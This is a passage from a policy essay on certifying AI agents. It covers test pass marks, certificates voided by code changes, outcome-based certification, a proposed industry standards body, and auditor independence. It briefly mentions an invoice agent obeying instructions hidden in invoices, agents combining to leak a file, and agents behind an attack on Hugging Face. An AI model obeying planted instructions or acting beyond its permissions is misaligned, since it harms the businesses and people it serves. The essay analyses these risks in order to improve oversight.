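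| Element | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Read invoices, look up orders, request payments and ask staff, but never edit supplier records |
| Domain | Invoices, orders and payments, but not hiring or credit |
| Safety properties, which must hold in every run | Never pay an account outside the supplier record, and never pay an order twice |
| Governance constraints | The tax, data protection and sanctions rules that apply to payments |
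| Autonomy level | Act within the limits and ask when unsure |

The last entry is the third of four levels on their own scale, which runs from suggesting actions to working without supervision inside the envelope. Agents at higher levels must pass more tests and reach a higher pass mark.

Software would generate the tests from an "ontology", a formal description of an industry's roles, terms and rules. Each rule produces at least one case in which the agent should apply it and one in which the agent should catch a violation. Rules that contain a number also produce cases just above and below that number. An AI model then judges the agent's answers. An agent that passes at least 95% of the tests is approved. Between 80% and 95%, a person decides. Below 80%, the software blocks deployment.

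These pass marks are poorly suited to safety properties that must hold every time. Suppose that 40 out of 1,000 tests include an invoice with a hidden instruction. An agent that obeys all 40 instructions but handles everything else perfectly scores 96% and is approved. The scheme also needs a rule that an agent fails if it breaches any safety property even once.

Tuan and Sanyal's pilot study examined how well the tests were written and did not measure whether certified agents cause less harm. They had a model write 1,800 test scenarios for agents in banking, financial technology, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam, then checked the scenarios against 125 legal requirements. Scenarios based on the ontology covered 48% of the requirements, compared with 33% for scenarios built around imaginary users. A simple request for scenarios covered 41%, and giving the model the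 same industry material as ordinary text covered 45%. The ontology had no statistically reliable advantage over either of these two methods.

The proposed certificate requires 95% coverage. Each set in the pilot had only 30 scenarios for 25 requirements, so larger sets would probably cover more. Tuan and Sanyal planted 25 faults in agents, and the ontology-based scenarios exposed 40% of them. When two other models wrote the scenarios, the figures were 51% and 56%.

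No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass mark, and nobody has compared either pass mark with the rate of incidents in real use. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that the same model wrote and judged the scenarios in the main experiment, and that one person designed both the ontology and the list of legal requirements. Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform.

### Changes that should void a certificate

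The strongest part of the proposal is that each certificate applies to only one version of the agent. A digital signature ties the certificate to the agent's code, its model version and the ontology version. If any of these changes, the certificate no longer applies.

A case from a Vietnamese bank shows why small changes matter. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent alongside the bank's normal process for screening new customers. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A certificate that lapsed only after "major" changes might have stayed valid after a change to that rule.

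A new model, or any change to the invoice agent's instructions, tools, permissions or payment limit, should void its certificate. A change to the payment program should also void it. Letting anyone new edit the supplier record should void it too, even though the agent itself would stay the same, because the tests assumed that the record was correct.

The agent's growing memory is harder to handle, because it isn't among the three items the signature covers. The certificate could state how much memory the tests covered and expire when the agent's memory exceeds that amount. The certificate should also have an expiry date, which Tuan and Sanyal require but leave for others to set.

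Rules that void a certificate whenever the code changes are expensive to follow. A vendor that updates its agent every week would have to recertify it every week. Only automatic testing could keep up, and developers who see the same tests each time may tune the agent to pass them. Certifiers could reduce the burden by accepting a plan that lists some changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical software.

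Certifying agents separately also doesn't show what they might do as a group. Tuan and Sanyal raise this problem but leave most of it to future work. One of their suggestions is to define a group's envelope as the overlap of its members' envelopes. But the file-reading agent and the email agent described earlier have no permissions in common, so this definition would imply that they can do nothing as a group, even though together they can leak a file.

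### Certifying results

The Digital Trust Council, which compares buying AI with buying a car, wants certificates to cover what happens after an AI system goes into use. In its July 2026 proposal, Papakonstantinou and colleagues reviewed ten existing tools for governing AI, including the EU's conformity assessment for high-risk systems, and found that none required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. For the invoice agent, such evidence might show that suppliers are paid sooner and fewer payments are misdirected than when clerks did the work.

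Papakonstantinou and colleagues draw lessons from three sectors:

- **Healthcare** ranks evidence by strength, from expert opinion up to randomised trials and reviews that combine many studies. An AI certificate could likewise show how good the evidence is, without demanding a clinical trial from everyone.
- **Green building** uses a rating system called LEED, which awards points for energy, water, materials and other features. A building can earn one of four levels without being perfect at anything.
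- **Data security** has SOC 2, an independent audit of how a service company protects its customers' data. No law made it compulsory, but large customers began refusing to buy from vendors that didn't have it.

LEED is the riskiest of the three to copy because it lets a building make up for wasting water by saving energy. An agent that pays fraudsters shouldn't be able to offset that failure by paying everyone else quickly. The proposal partly avoids this problem by calling for a minimum standard on risk as well as evidence of benefit.

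SOC 2 is more encouraging, because the invoice company could refuse to buy an uncertified agent without waiting for Congress or anyone else to act. Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge that buyers may keep choosing on price or convenience, so they want certificates to affect purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' decisions.

Critics say certification isn't feasible because most organisations can't yet measure what it would require. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that leading AI developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records. A certifier would put these into a standard form and verify them. The lowest tier of certification would rely on existing evidence, while higher tiers would require stronger proof of benefit.

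This is a good answer for a large AI developer, but a small vendor of invoice agents may have few such records. Much of the existing evidence is also about models alone, a focus the same paper criticises as too narrow.

Others object that legislation would be more legitimate than a voluntary scheme. Papakonstantinou and colleagues agree that the law should set the minimum, but they argue that certification can start before lawmakers act. They cite a Connecticut law from June 2026 that creates a pilot for "independent verification organizations". These private organizations would assess whether AI systems meet safety goals set by the state.

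### Supervising the company

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerage firms. He suggested it as an alternative to a new federal agency, according to 金融界's Chinese-language report *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects their firms, sets exams for their staff, and can fine or expel those who break the rules. It doesn't certify that any particular share is a good investment. A similar body for AI would examine how a developer tests its models, reports incidents and decides what to release.

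Certifying the company has an advantage when products change quickly, because supervision continues when one model replaces another. But it gives buyers less information about each product. A well-run developer can still release a bad model, and an inspection of the developer wouldn't cover the invoice agent's payment limit or supplier record. The UN rules for driverless cars require checks on both the manufacturer and the driving system.

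On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

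Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Nobody had publicly explained how the body would enforce its standards. The planners were also discussing whether it should test models itself, which a centre in the US Commerce Department already does.

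Self-regulation was partly a fallback, since the companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order to create one, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, another Chinese-language account. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

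On 29 September those three companies, along with Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a White House document that promises independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

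The planned body would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. American law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business, whereas an AI developer expelled from a voluntary body could keep selling its models. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, also oversees FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

Supporters could reply that large customers might require membership, as they did with SOC 2. That might work for models sold to businesses, but it would do little about models that developers use only internally. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, for example, came mostly from agents running on an internal research model.

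### Industry money and control

Both models for an AI regulator under discussion in Washington in early September would have put industry in charge, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). Later that month, Bill Gates said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI, as Stan reported.

The companies could write weak rules for themselves or rules that hurt their competitors. 李 reported that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people feared that the body would create a barrier to entry and make it hard for some competitors, especially developers of open models, to help set the standards. Meta's opposition may reflect this concern, its own commercial interests, or both.

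When developers choose and pay their certifiers, a strict certifier may lose customers to a lenient one, even if the rules are good. The body could reduce this pressure to be lenient by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also call for governance in the public interest, disclosure of conflicts of interest, independent oversight, and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent verdicts.

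Government control doesn't guarantee independence either. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which is supposed to be independent, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This weakens the case for relying only on a government tester, but it doesn't show that industry would do better. Connecticut's arrangement at least separates the people who set the goals from those who check whether they are met.

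The small number of experts makes separation harder. 李 lists Beth Barnes, METR's founder, among the people the planners had considered as scientific adviser, some of whom had not been approached. METR already reviews the safety work of companies that would run the new body. If Barnes took the job, the industry might gain a capable adviser, but its most experienced outside critic might become less independent.

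### Evidence that buyers can't see

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits". But even an independent audit may rely on evidence the public never sees.

There are good reasons for some secrecy. Developers could train their agents to pass published tests, and a list of the invoice agent's failures would help fraudsters. Companies also have a commercial reason to publish little because, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues explain, documenting a system's weaknesses gives regulators, competitors and people who might sue information they can use against the company.

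An outside certifier could examine the evidence in confidence and publish its methods, its conclusions and a list of anything it was not allowed to see. METR did much of this when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI set the dates and had to agree to the scope. A stronger scheme would give the certifier the right to choose what to inspect.

Tuan and Sanyal's certificate would include the tests and results, and software could check its signature. The signature would show that nobody had altered the certificate and that it belonged to a particular version of the agent, but not that the tests were good.

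### False confidence

A certificate can make people less careful. Suppose an uncertified invoice agent makes ten wrong payment requests a year and the finance manager catches five. A certified agent makes only seven, but the manager trusts the certificate and stops checking, so seven wrong payments get through instead of five.

Supporters can fairly reply that buyers of uncertified agents aren't always careful either. Many rely on the vendor's advertising, and an honest certificate is better than advertising. Whether certification helps therefore depends partly on what the buyer would otherwise do to check the agent.

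The wording of the certificate also matters, because a buyer who sees only "Approved" may assume there is nothing left to check. A certificate could instead state that the examiner tested payments below $5,000 to known suppliers, did not test replies to suppliers, and assumed that staff confirm new account numbers by phone. The finance manager would then know what she still had to check.

### Quality by design

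An essay from the Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group in Washington, argues that certification should not serve as permission to use AI. It instead recommends "quality by design", an approach from drug manufacturing.

Quality by design is an alternative to testing a sample from each batch of pills and throwing the batch away if the sample fails. The manufacturer first works out which properties of the pill matter to patients, such as how quickly it dissolves. It then studies how the ingredients and machine settings affect those properties, and finds a range of settings that reliably produces good pills. Once regulators approve the range, the manufacturer can adjust its machines within it without asking again.

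The approach would suit the ordinary software around the invoice agent. Engineers understand how a payment limit or an approved-payee list affects the result, and they could establish a safe range for each. The approach is much harder to apply to the agent's language model, because nobody knows which range of training settings would reliably produce a model that ignores instructions hidden in invoices.

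The comparison also doesn't support the essay's larger conclusion. Regulators must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, however well the company designed its factory. Drug makers use quality by design as part of their case for approval, and AI developers could do the same.

### Who would do the checking

All these schemes need competent assessors. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, the British government found that buyers had trouble judging the quality of assurance services, that assessors lacked some of the necessary skills, and that developers often didn't give them enough information about their systems. It also announced an £11 million fund to support research into new methods.

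The roadmap proposed starting with the assessors rather than certifying AI systems straight away. It called for a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need, as groundwork for certifying them later. This order is sensible because a certificate means little if the assessor doesn't know how to test an agent.

The planned American body would also set qualifications for auditors. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic control that process, they will help decide who may audit them. They could instead leave the decision to a separate board that includes customers, insurers and independent researchers, and give developers a minority of the seats.
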